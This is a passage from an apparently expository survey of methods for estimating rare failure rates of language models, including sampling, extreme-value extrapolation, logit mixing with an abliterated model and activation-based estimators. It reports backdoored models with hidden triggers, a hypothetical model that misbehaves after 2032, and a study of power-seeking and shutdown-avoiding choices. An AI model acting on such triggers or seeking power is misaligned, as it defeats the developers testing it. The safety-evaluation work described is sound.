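Dorman and colleagues use a related method that favours rare outputs more strongly at each step. They studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, according to a standard readability index. Their random walk starts with a finished story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new story, favouring harder text. This preference grows over ten steps, and a final reweighting combines all the stories into estimates for the original model.

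Using about 400 million tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than naive sampling could detect with the same number of tokens. The smallest estimates remain uncertain, since doubling the length of the walks changed some of them by almost their full value. Dorman and colleagues still think they are probably of the right order of magnitude.

The texts that scored as hardest to read were full of long strings of repeated syllables, such as the character name "Trurururu", because the index treats long words as difficult. A search of this kind finds whatever raises the score, which can reveal unexpected behaviour but may also lead away from the failure the developer had in mind. Dorman and colleagues say that testers will need a smoother substitute score for failures that leave no trace in most outputs.

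Another approach is to predict how likely an unfinished answer is to end in the failure. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes an ideal sampler, which would produce each partial answer as often as it occurs at the start of completed failures. The method approximates this with learned "twist" functions, which steer the model towards beginnings likely to end in the failure. In August 2026, four of the five researchers behind the weighted-ensemble paper proposed a multilevel version for rare events in language models. They class it with methods that sample from a proposal distribution and correct with weights.

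Weighted ensembles, the newer method from Liu and colleagues, don't need a proposal. The original model generates all the text, and the method only changes how many continuations each partial answer gets. It periodically sorts the partial answers into groups with similar prospects and gives each group about the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight equally.

For example, 990 of 1,000 partial stories might look harmless and ten suspicious, each with a weight of 0.001. The method continues 500 copies from each group. The suspicious group has a total weight of 0.01, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If five of them end in a failure and none of the harmless ones do, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

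The estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but poorly chosen groups make it erratic. Liu and colleagues grouped partial stories by the model's activations early in the story, when toxicity scores are not very informative, and by toxicity scores later. For one prompt, with a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10^-5, their best versions were as accurate as naive sampling with about twice as many samples. With random groups, the method did worse than naive sampling and returned zero in 91% of runs.

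The average over 40 runs came within 1% of the reference value for one version, but this agreement is partly luck. The reference value is based on only about 13 failures in a million stories, so its error is about 28%. The estimates from single runs also varied by more than the probability being estimated.

Liu and colleagues tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues on the same prompt. Estimates from both methods varied more between runs than estimates from naive sampling would have with the same budget, so a proposal can make estimates worse. The result doesn't refute the saving that Angell and colleagues measured, because it comes from a rival team's set-up, with a tiny model and a different failure.

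Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In the earlier test with the lower toxicity threshold, the versions that used activations stayed within about 2% of the reference on average, because their samples still came from the original model.

### When no sample fails

All of these methods must run the detector C on their samples. This is quick if C is a small classifier. If C is a team of reviewers who need a month for each program, as in an earlier example, even 1,000 samples would take 83 years. A smooth substitute score can guide the search, but C is still needed to determine which of the final samples count as failures.

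The methods also have to find at least one failure. If they find none, their estimate is zero, which is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than a clean result from naive sampling. The earlier 95% upper bound of about 3/n becomes K × 3/n, where K is the largest value of p(x)/q(x) over all x. K is at least 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Testers could use a smaller K only if they knew which x could be failures.

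A rare failure may also be impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a 256-bit number, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, so any estimate based on searching would be zero. Yet the probability is easy to work out without searching, because the hash behaves like a random number, which gives each output a probability of about 1 in 2^256.

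## Extrapolating from cases where the failure is more likely

Extrapolation can sometimes produce a useful estimate without any observed failures, which sampling methods cannot do. Developers measure how the risk changes across cases where it is large enough to measure, then extend the trend to cases where it is too small. Hydrologists similarly use a century of river levels to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years.

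For language models, a developer can extrapolate from a few queries to many, as Jones and colleagues do, or from a less safe model to the one it wants to release. Both approaches can greatly reduce the sampling needed, but only if the failure follows the extrapolated trend.

### The largest of many draws

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many random numbers. Its central theorem, named after Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko, is a counterpart of the rule that the average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve. If the distribution of the largest of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Random numbers between 0 and 1, which have a hard upper limit, lead to the reverse Weibull family. Quantities with a heavy tail, such as personal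 fortunes, lead to the Fréchet family. Many distributions in between, including the bell curve, lead to the Gumbel family.

So few shapes are possible because the largest of 1,000 draws is also the largest of ten numbers, each the largest of 100 draws. Once the shape has settled, taking the largest of ten draws from the distribution can only shift or rescale it, and only these three families have that property.

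The simplest example is the exponential distribution, in which a draw exceeds t with probability e^(−t). With natural logarithms, the chance that none of n draws exceeds log n + t is

(1 − e^(−t)/n)^n ≈ e^(−e^(−t)),

which is the Gumbel distribution. The right-hand side doesn't contain n. Drawing ten times as many numbers therefore raises the largest one by about log 10, or 2.3, and leaves its spread the same. Plotted against log n, the typical largest draw follows a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to a small sample and extend to a large one.

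The theorem doesn't guarantee a straight line. For example, the largest of n draws from a bell curve also tends towards the Gumbel shape, but it grows more and more slowly when plotted against log n. A forecaster also can't use the theorem to work out how large n must be before the standard shape is a good approximation.

### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Jones and colleagues apply this idea to elicitation probabilities (each query's chance of producing the target behaviour), because the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk.

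The fastest way to compute this chance is to write down one specific harmful answer in advance and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. Jones and colleagues also computed the probability of a revealing keyword, given the words before it in the harmful answer. Sampling many answers and counting those that contain the keyword comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, but takes much more computation.

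They then turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of 10^-9 has a score of −3.0, and a probability of 0.9 has a score of 2.3. As p approaches 1, the score grows without limit, so a line drawn through the scores cannot predict a probability above 1.

From the rank of each of the ten highest scores, they estimate the share S of queries that score higher, and they fit the line log S = aψ + b by least squares. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast for the worst of n queries:

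ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

They call this the Gumbel-tail method. They expect a Gumbel shape by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a model's loss falls predictably as computation increases. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a form of optimisation, so they expect similar regularity. The analogy motivates the method but doesn't prove that the tail has a Gumbel shape, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

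Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and fits a line that puts the worst of 100 queries at 10^-12 and the worst of 1,000 at 10^-9. (In the formula, a is about −8.0 and b is about −31.2.) The line continues as follows.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.32 | 10^-12 |
| 1,000 | −3.03 | 10^-9 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.74 | 1.8 × 10^-7 |
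| 100,000 (forecast) | −2.46 | 8.7 × 10^-6 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.29 to the score, which shrinks the probability's base-10 exponent by a quarter, from −12 to −9, then to −6.75 and −5.06. The developer would need about a billion answers to the worst tested query to see one failure, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail once in about 115,000 answers.

The same line also gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold. In the example, about one query in 650 trillion would produce a failure at least half the time. Jones and colleagues also use the forecast probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n queries once. They find that this chance can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce a failure.

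A fitted line can predict that some query will be more likely to cause a failure than any in the test set. The formula that Angell and colleagues applied to reworded queries could not do this. However, the line must be fitted to accurate probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests using a more precise estimator for individual queries and using its results in the forecast.

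### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and producing or handling 9 biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers removed those that gave away the keyword. They computed elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the actual values.

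They also studied misaligned choices by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using as "queries" 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. Under each prompt, the model answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. One question asked whether it would rather analyse a government agency's existing policies or create new ones, and creating new ones counted as power-seeking.

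The baseline, which Jones and colleagues call the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
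| Dangerous instructions: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous instructions: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but its forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For dangerous instructions, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of more than 2,000, measured on a logarithmic scale. Larger test sets improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

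The errors for the worst prompt in the misalignment tests look tiny partly because the probabilities were large. When no tested prompt made the misaligned option more likely than not, which is when a developer would most want a forecast, the error rose to 0.19, against 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled answers instead of one fixed sentence. The forecast's average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no deployment query would be worse than the worst tested one. When the worst query in deployment succeeded more than half the time and no tested query had, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

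The method can also help plan red-teaming. Jones and colleagues used it to predict whether a red team with a fixed budget would find a worse query by drawing many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options' results differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

These tests cover deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues note that they could have tested every query directly at that scale, which they chose so that they could check the forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But changing one point can substantially change a line fitted to only ten. If the worst of 100 queries in the example had a probability of 10^-11 instead of 10^-12, the forecast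 for 100,000 queries would drop from 8.7 × 10^-6 to about 10^-6. The estimated share of queries that fail at least half the time would drop much further, from one in 650 trillion to about one in 10^20.

### Forecasts on real users' prompts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) contains the most detailed check of the method so far. Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They made forecasts for eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random prompts.

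When the line was fitted to 44 prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the predicted one, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

This was a hard test, since even the smallest test sets in the original work had 100 queries. Tests with 5,000 prompts used five other scores, including reply length and a similar measure of offensive first words, and the average forecast was too high for four of them. So the method has no constant bias that a developer could correct.

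Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes, one of which would remain even if the true tail were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of m scores as one that a share 1/(m + 1) of queries would exceed, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is usually rarer than that. The fitted line therefore rises too steeply. When a developer extrapolates from ten scores to 100 times as many queries, the average forecast matches the worst of about 4.6 times as many queries as intended. This may help explain why only 34% of the original worst-query forecasts for dangerous instructions were too low. Changing how the method converts ranks into shares can remove this bias but not the random error.

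The tail may also bend away from the fitted line. The forecast is too low if scores near the top grow faster than the line, and too high if they approach a ceiling. Other curves can fit a bend better than a straight line. But Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no curve fitted to the test scores will correct the forecast if deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of query that is missing from the test set.

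### From a less safe model to the original

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri published a method that keeps the query fixed and varies the model. Logit Path Extrapolation needs a less safe variant of the model under test. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an "abliterated" version of it, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing. At every step of an answer, the method mixes the two models' logits for each possible next token:

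mixed logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit.

It then draws a token from the mixture and repeats this until the answer is complete. Setting α = 1 gives the original model, and α = 0 gives the less safe one.

Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate (the share of answers that comply with a harmful request) falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, except where compliance is common. They start near the original model and lower α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half comply. They then work back towards the original model, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stop when none comply. They fit a line to the logarithms of the rates below 50% and extend it to α = 1, the original model.

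For example, the mixture might comply 40% of the time at α = 0.5, 8% at 0.6 and 1.6% at 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of five with each increase of 0.1, so three more steps give an estimate of 0.0128% at α = 1, or about one in 7,800. This estimate doesn't require sampling any answers from the original model.

A simplified case suggests why the line is straight. Suppose the model can only comply or refuse, and its first token determines which. The logarithm of the odds of complying is then the difference between two logits, which changes linearly with α. When compliance is rare, its odds and probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the probability is also nearly linear in α. As compliance becomes common, the probability levels off towards 1, which is a good reason to exclude those points. Real answers involve hundreds of choices, so for them the straight line is only an empirical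 regularity.

Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They kept the prompts for which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 answers, then checked whether it complied at least once in 100,000. The method separated the prompts that got at least one compliant answer from those that got none as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. It also did better than importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew answers directly from the abliterated model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

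The saving applies to ranking prompts, not to estimating their rates accurately. Success was measured as the chance that a prompt with at least one compliant answer receives a higher estimate than a prompt with none, so multiplying every estimate by 100 would not change the result. Sorting prompts into these two groups also depends on a language-model judge, and with 100,000 answers per prompt, even very rare false alarms could put safe prompts in the wrong group.

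The paper acknowledges two limits. The method requires a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and the straight line may not hold in other settings. If the line does hold, the method should, according to the paper, work for any test that a model can pass or fail, including a whole red-teaming procedure with many turns.

A related technique goes past the trained model instead of stopping between two models. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference:

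amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before).

In one test, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification raised the rate to one in 30. This makes rare behaviour much easier to discover, but Goodfire states that the method doesn't measure how common the behaviour is, because it deliberately inflates the rate.

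### A failure that lies off the curve

The forecasts all depend on the assumption that the unseen failure follows the same trend as the measured cases. This is plausible when one tendency produces both. If a model has a slight tendency to answer dangerous questions, some wordings will trigger it more than others, and the worst of 100,000 wordings may well trigger the same tendency as the worst of 1,000, only more strongly.

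Suppose that a model behaves exactly like the one in the worked example, except that it always fails when a query contains a certain odd string. One deployment query in 20,000 contains the string, and no other query resembles it. A random test set of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no query with the string, while 100,000 deployment queries have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. The developer therefore has a 94% chance of seeing nothing unusual in testing and then encountering the failure in deployment. The forecast for the worst query is still 8.7 × 10^-6, but the true value is 1, about 115,000 times as high.

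The test scores are identical to those of a model without the trigger, so any statistical method that uses only those scores, however good, must give the same forecast for both models. The 3/n bound is weaker but still correct here, since 1,000 clean tests show only that fewer than about 0.3% of queries trigger the failure.

Varying the model doesn't solve the problem either, because removing refusals might not make the hidden behaviour appear in queries without the string. The mixture would then not fail at any value of α, and there would be no points to fit a line to. In such cases, Pernice and Aranguri's procedure returns a default estimate of 10^-6, regardless of the true failure rate.

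A failure with two causes can be more misleading because the line still looks good. In the earlier example, the model's refusals weaken as α falls, and the estimate for the original model is 0.0128%. Suppose the model also has a fault that produces the harmful answer 0.1% of the time at every α. At α = 0.7, the fault would raise the rate only from 1.6% to 1.7%, too small a difference to detect in 100 answers. But the true rate for the original model would be about 0.113%, nearly nine times the estimate. A few thousand ordinary answers would reveal a fault this common, but not one that occurred once in a billion answers.

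Some models with hidden triggers occasionally misbehave without the trigger. Goodfire tested a model that other researchers had trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a prompt contained a particular marker. Even without the marker, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. However, Goodfire notes that a perfect example of such a model would never produce the phrase without its trigger. A model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 need not behave even slightly worse when given a number that is nearly right.

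Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the first to the second. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal them. But the training data included the rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the small test sets usually missed, and the researchers tested only kinds of prompt they had trained on. The method therefore doesn't cover a trigger that nobody has included in the training data.

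A shift in the source of queries can have the same effect as a missing trigger. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast. That would help with gradual changes, but the first query to contain an unknown trigger could still cause a catastrophe without any earlier rise in those probabilities.

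Extrapolation therefore requires a way to score requests as well as a definition of the failure. In the chemical plant example, a developer would need either a detector for the hidden flaw or the text of a flawed program whose probability the model can compute. The test requests would also have to bring out the flaw to different degrees, so that the developer could extrapolate from their scores to the worst request. If the assistant inserts the flaw only when it recognises one particular plant, the scores for requests about other plants may show no trend to extrapolate.

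## Estimating from the spread of a model's activations

Developers can sometimes estimate how often a model will fail without seeing the failure or anything close to it. For the earlier model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, for example, searching for an input that produces a chosen output is hopeless. But developers could run the model on a few thousand ordinary inputs and find that each of the 256 output bits is 1 about half the time and that no bit helps to predict another. Multiplying 256 halves together gives the chosen output a probability of 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

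For long inputs, this estimate should be extremely accurate. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 2^1556 inputs of 100 tokens. If the hash spreads them evenly, about 2^1300 inputs lead to each output. With inputs of only ten tokens, there are far more outputs than inputs, so nearly every output has a true probability of zero. The estimate is then wrong for almost every individual output, although it is still right on average across all of them.

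ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies similar reasoning to neural networks and calls it activation extrapolation. The developer runs the model on ordinary inputs from D, records its activations and fits a probability distribution to them. The estimate is the probability that this distribution assigns to activations that make the model fail, which can be above zero even if none of the recorded activations did. The developer needs only samples from D, whereas importance sampling also requires the probability of each input.

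The calculation often relies on a presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think they are correlated. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that represents each action as a point in space and flags it if it lies too far out in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose a developer finds a feature inside the model responsible for each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100. Treating the features as independent gives an estimate of (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. But if all 20 features had the same cause, the true probability could be as high as one in 100.

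Researchers have tried three methods of this kind on small language models, counting a failure whenever the next token is one particular target. These models turn their input into a final activation of 512 numbers, which they use to calculate a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The next token is the target if its logit is higher than the other 48,261. Each comparison defines a flat boundary in the 512-dimensional activation space, and the failure region is the set of points on the target's side of every boundary.

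### A bell curve for the gap

Gaussian Logit Difference, which Wu and Hilton use as a simple baseline, reduces each activation to one number. For every sampled input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit of any token. This gap is zero when the target wins and negative otherwise. The method calculates the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, and takes the area above zero under the matching bell curve as its estimate. (In practice, Wu and Hilton use a formula based on the height of the curve, which closely follows this area far from the mean.)

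For example, if the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero lies five standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated probability is about one in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation were 10% smaller, the estimate would be about 20 times lower. This sensitivity is manageable because 65,536 samples from a bell curve are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 0.3%.

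The shape of the curve is a bigger problem. Like a bell curve, Student's t-distribution has a single central peak, but its tails are heavier. If zero lies 20 standard deviations above the mean, a bell curve gives a failure probability of about 3 × 10^-89, while a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom (the number that sets how heavy its tails are) gives about 8 × 10^-7. A developer with 65,536 samples would probably see no failure in either case. With the t-distribution, the samples would show that the tails were heavier than a bell curve's, but not whether they stayed that heavy as far as the failure region.

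### Recombining the parts of an activation

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) extracts more information from the same samples by mixing them. For example, suppose that an activation consists of only two numbers, a and b, and the model fails when they add up to 6. Each number is 3 on one input in 1,000, −3 on one input in 1,000, and 0 on the rest.

Among 10,000 samples, about ten will have a = 3 and about ten will have b = 3, but probably none will have both. Pairing every a with every b produces 100 million synthetic activations. About 10 × 10 = 100 of these add up to 6, so the estimated probability is one in a million.

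| How the large values of a and b occur | True probability of failure | Estimate from recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Often on the same inputs | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Never on the same input | 0 | 1 in 1 million |

In all three rows, a and b are uncorrelated. Correlation measures only whether one number tends to rise or fall with the other, and here two large values have the same sign exactly as often as opposite signs. Samples from the three rows would usually look alike too. Even in the middle row, 10,000 samples have a 67% chance of including no input where both numbers are large. With more samples, the recombined estimate would still settle at one in a million, whatever the true probability was.

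A real activation doesn't come in two ready-made parts, so QLD has to choose them:

1. Record the final activations for n inputs drawn from D.
2. "Whiten" the activations by shifting and rescaling them, so that they have an average of zero, every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that makes the model output the target. If the activations followed a bell curve in every direction, this would be the most likely activation that leads to the failure.
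4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a part b at right angles to it. Whitening ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the combinations that fall in the failure region.

With n = 65,536, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. Because the failure region has flat boundaries, the values of a that cause a failure with a given b form a single unbroken range. The computer can therefore sort the a values once and count how many fall in the range for each b, instead of checking every activation.

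QLD works well only if a and b are independent and contribute about equally to the failure. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion and depends on a alone. The 65,536 samples will almost certainly not include an a large enough to cause it, and recombining them can't create one. If the failure instead needs both an a and a b that each occur in about one in 32,000 inputs, the samples should contain about two of each. These make four failing combinations out of 4.3 billion, which is close to the true rate. But the combinations reuse the same 65,536 samples, so they contain less information than 4.3 billion fresh inputs would. In this example, the samples have about a one in four chance of lacking the necessary a or b, which would make the estimate zero.

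### Moving towards the failure in stages

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu replace recombination with Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), a version of the staged splitting method described earlier for text. GA-AMLS searches activations instead of inputs, so it never has to find a sequence of tokens that causes the failure.

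GA-AMLS starts from 65,536 recorded activations, taken just before the model's last normalisation step so that the search can move freely in any direction. After whitening them, it adopts a "prior", a distribution that describes how likely each activation is on ordinary inputs. The prior treats the 512 coordinates as independent and gives each one a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

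1. Pick 2,000 of the recorded activations as starting points.
2. Score each one by the target's logit minus the best logit of any other token. The failure region begins at zero.
3. Set a threshold that the top 40% of the scores reach, or zero if that is lower. Discard the activations below it and copy the others at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy 900 times at random, rejecting any step that would take its score below the threshold.
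5. Return to step 2 until the threshold is zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage.

If 40% survive each time, a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages. For each move in step 4, the algorithm proposes

u′ = u + h × ∇log π(u) + √(2h) × ξ,

where u is the current activation, h is the step size, π is the prior and ξ is random noise from a bell curve. The middle term pulls u back towards typical activations, while the noise lets it explore. A final random decision on whether to accept the step ensures that the copies visit the space above the threshold in the proportions that the prior gives. Only the rising threshold pushes them towards the failure.

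All this makes GA-AMLS 300 to 400 times slower than QLD, but it lets the developer see which distribution the estimate assumes and replace it with a better one.

### Where the fitted distribution goes wrong

Treating uncorrelated parts as independent would be justified if the activations jointly followed a bell curve, because uncorrelated parts of such a distribution are always independent. Real activations don't follow one. They have heavy tails, and a few dimensions vary by orders of magnitude more than the rest. Whitening evens out the variances but leaves other kinds of dependence in place. Parulekar and Liu find that in practice QLD mostly overestimates the probability of rare tokens, as in the last row of the table above, where the large values never coincide.

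GA-AMLS has a similar weakness, because its prior also treats the coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this and tested how much the choice of prior matters, using 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions. On strings of hexadecimal characters, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a bell-curve prior, compared with one with the standard prior and none with a prior that had even heavier tails. The choice made little difference on the other two distributions.

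Parulekar and Liu also tried a prior in which the coordinates tend to become large together. This fixed the estimate for the one remaining token, which suggests that dependence between coordinates matters, though one token is weak evidence. The low estimates are less likely to come from too short a random walk, because in the runs they examined, scores stopped being correlated with earlier scores within about 13 of the 900 steps.

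The researchers chose the t-distribution by testing on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, which are common enough to measure by counting. A developer estimating the probability of a catastrophe would have to assume that a prior chosen on harmless, more frequent events also has the right tails for the catastrophe.

A fitted distribution can also give weight to activations that no input produces. There are only finitely many inputs of a given length, while activations can vary continuously, so inputs produce almost none of the points in activation space. This is harmless if there are real activations nearby that behave the same way. But the search may reach a region where the model's activations never fall, and find a failure there that can't happen. The activation with a = 3 and b = 3 in the last row of the table is an example.

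Fitting the prior to recorded activations keeps the search near real ones at first, but does so less reliably as the search moves further into the tail. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining the estimate with checks on actual inputs. Finding an input that triggers a failure confirms it, but not finding one doesn't rule the failure out, because the reason for using activations was to avoid having to search for a failing input.

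### A mechanism that stays silent

Suppose a model calculates the SHA-256 hash of its input, compares it with a stored number, and outputs the target token only if all 256 bits match. On every ordinary input the comparison fails, and the part of the model that would produce the target stays inactive. The final activations are the same as in a model without this part. GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS would therefore give the same estimate for both models, however many samples the developer recorded.

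The developer could get a better estimate by recording activations at the layer where the model compares the bits. Each bit would match on about half of the inputs, and multiplying the 256 fractions would give the correct probability of 2^-256. But the developer would have to know that the model fails when all 256 matches occur at that layer. An earlier layer may contain more evidence of how a failure could arise, but the developer then has to work out how the rest of the model uses it. The failure region is easy to specify at the final layer, but the activations there may no longer contain that evidence.

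Hilton uses his example of a model that waits for 2032 to argue that methods that use a model's internals are more promising than those that use only its outputs. Whether the spread of activations would expose this model depends on how it checks the date. If it keeps a running score of the evidence for 2032, the score would vary from input to input, and a developer could extrapolate from the highest values. But if the check returns a plain "no" on every sampled input, the developer has no spread to extrapolate from.

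Better tools for finding features don't automatically solve this. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, are networks that learn to break activations down into features, only a few of which are active on any one input. They are trained on samples that are unlikely to include a catastrophic input. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might help a lot in estimating the chance of a catastrophe but hardly help to describe ordinary activations. A tool trained to describe those activations is therefore unlikely to learn it.

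### Writing down the failure region

All three methods assume that the developer can identify which activations lead to the failure. When the failure is a single token, this takes 48,261 comparisons of logits. Nobody has an equivalent test for long actions, because the model computes new activations for every token it writes, and these depend on the tokens before it.

An exact description of the text isn't enough to estimate its probability. Matolcsi gives the example of estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from the dictionary, to write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A simple program can recognise this ending, but the model could reach it through an enormous number of unlikely stories, which have no known region of activation space in common. Matolcsi thinks reliably estimating this probability is clearly impossible. He doesn't prove this, but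 no published method comes close to doing it.

In principle, a developer could score every unfinished answer by the probability that it will end in the failure, then look for activations with high scores. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that before the model has written its first token, this score is the probability the developer wants to estimate. Training another network to predict the score would require examples of the failure, which are scarce to begin with.

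The Alignment Research Center instead treats the model M and the detector C as one network. If C is a neural network, the failure region is the set of the combined network's final activations for which C returns 1. In the chemical plant example, the developer could have the assistant write 65,536 control programs, run C on all of them and fit a distribution to C's final activations.

This defines a failure region, but the estimate then depends on how C responds to ordinary programs. If C detects the hidden flaw through a feature that is inactive on all 65,536 of them, the fitted distribution will miss it. And if C is a trusted model that reasons at length, as the Center plans, the developer must also find a failure region for that reasoning.

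## Deducing the probability from the model's weights

The estimators in the previous section fit a distribution to recorded activations, so they cannot account for a mechanism that stayed inactive in every recording. The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate the distribution from the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. A model normally passes one input through its layers in turn. The Center would instead pass a mathematical description of the whole input distribution D through the same layers and obtain the probability of failure at the end.

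Hilton illustrates the appeal of this approach with his model that waits for 2032. Suppose three of its neurons each respond to a different detail of a news article, such as the president's name, and the weights show that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. An estimator could work out how often that happens from each neuron's chance of being active, even if nobody had found an article that activated all three.

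The same reasoning works for the earlier model that compares the hash of its input with a stored number, because the weights show that the model outputs the target only if all 256 bits match.

### The presumption of independence

Both calculations rely on the presumption of independence, which the previous section described and which Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Unlike a proof, such an estimate may have to change if someone finds a reason why the quantities it treats as independent are related.

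The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a formula with five variables, each of which is true or false with equal chance:

(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5).

The formula is true if all three clauses in brackets are true. Each clause is false for only one of the eight ways of setting its three variables, so it is true with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, the formula would be true with probability (7/8)^3, or 0.67. But 20 of the 32 possible settings make the formula true, so the actual probability is 0.625.

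One can find the cause of the gap without trying all 32 settings. The first clause is false only if x3 is true, and the second only if x3 is false, so they can't both be false. The variables x4 and x2 rule out the other two pairs in the same way. Since no two clauses can be false together, their probabilities of being false add up to 3/8, and the formula is true with probability 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

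Listing the settings would have been just as easy in this example. But a formula with 1,000 variables has about 10^301 settings, which is too many to list, and a computer can still quickly look for pairs of clauses that share a variable.

### Following means and covariances through the layers

To apply this to a neural network, the Center again treats the model M and the detector C as one longer network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimator describes the activations at each layer with a simple kind of distribution and uses the weights to work out the next layer's distribution.

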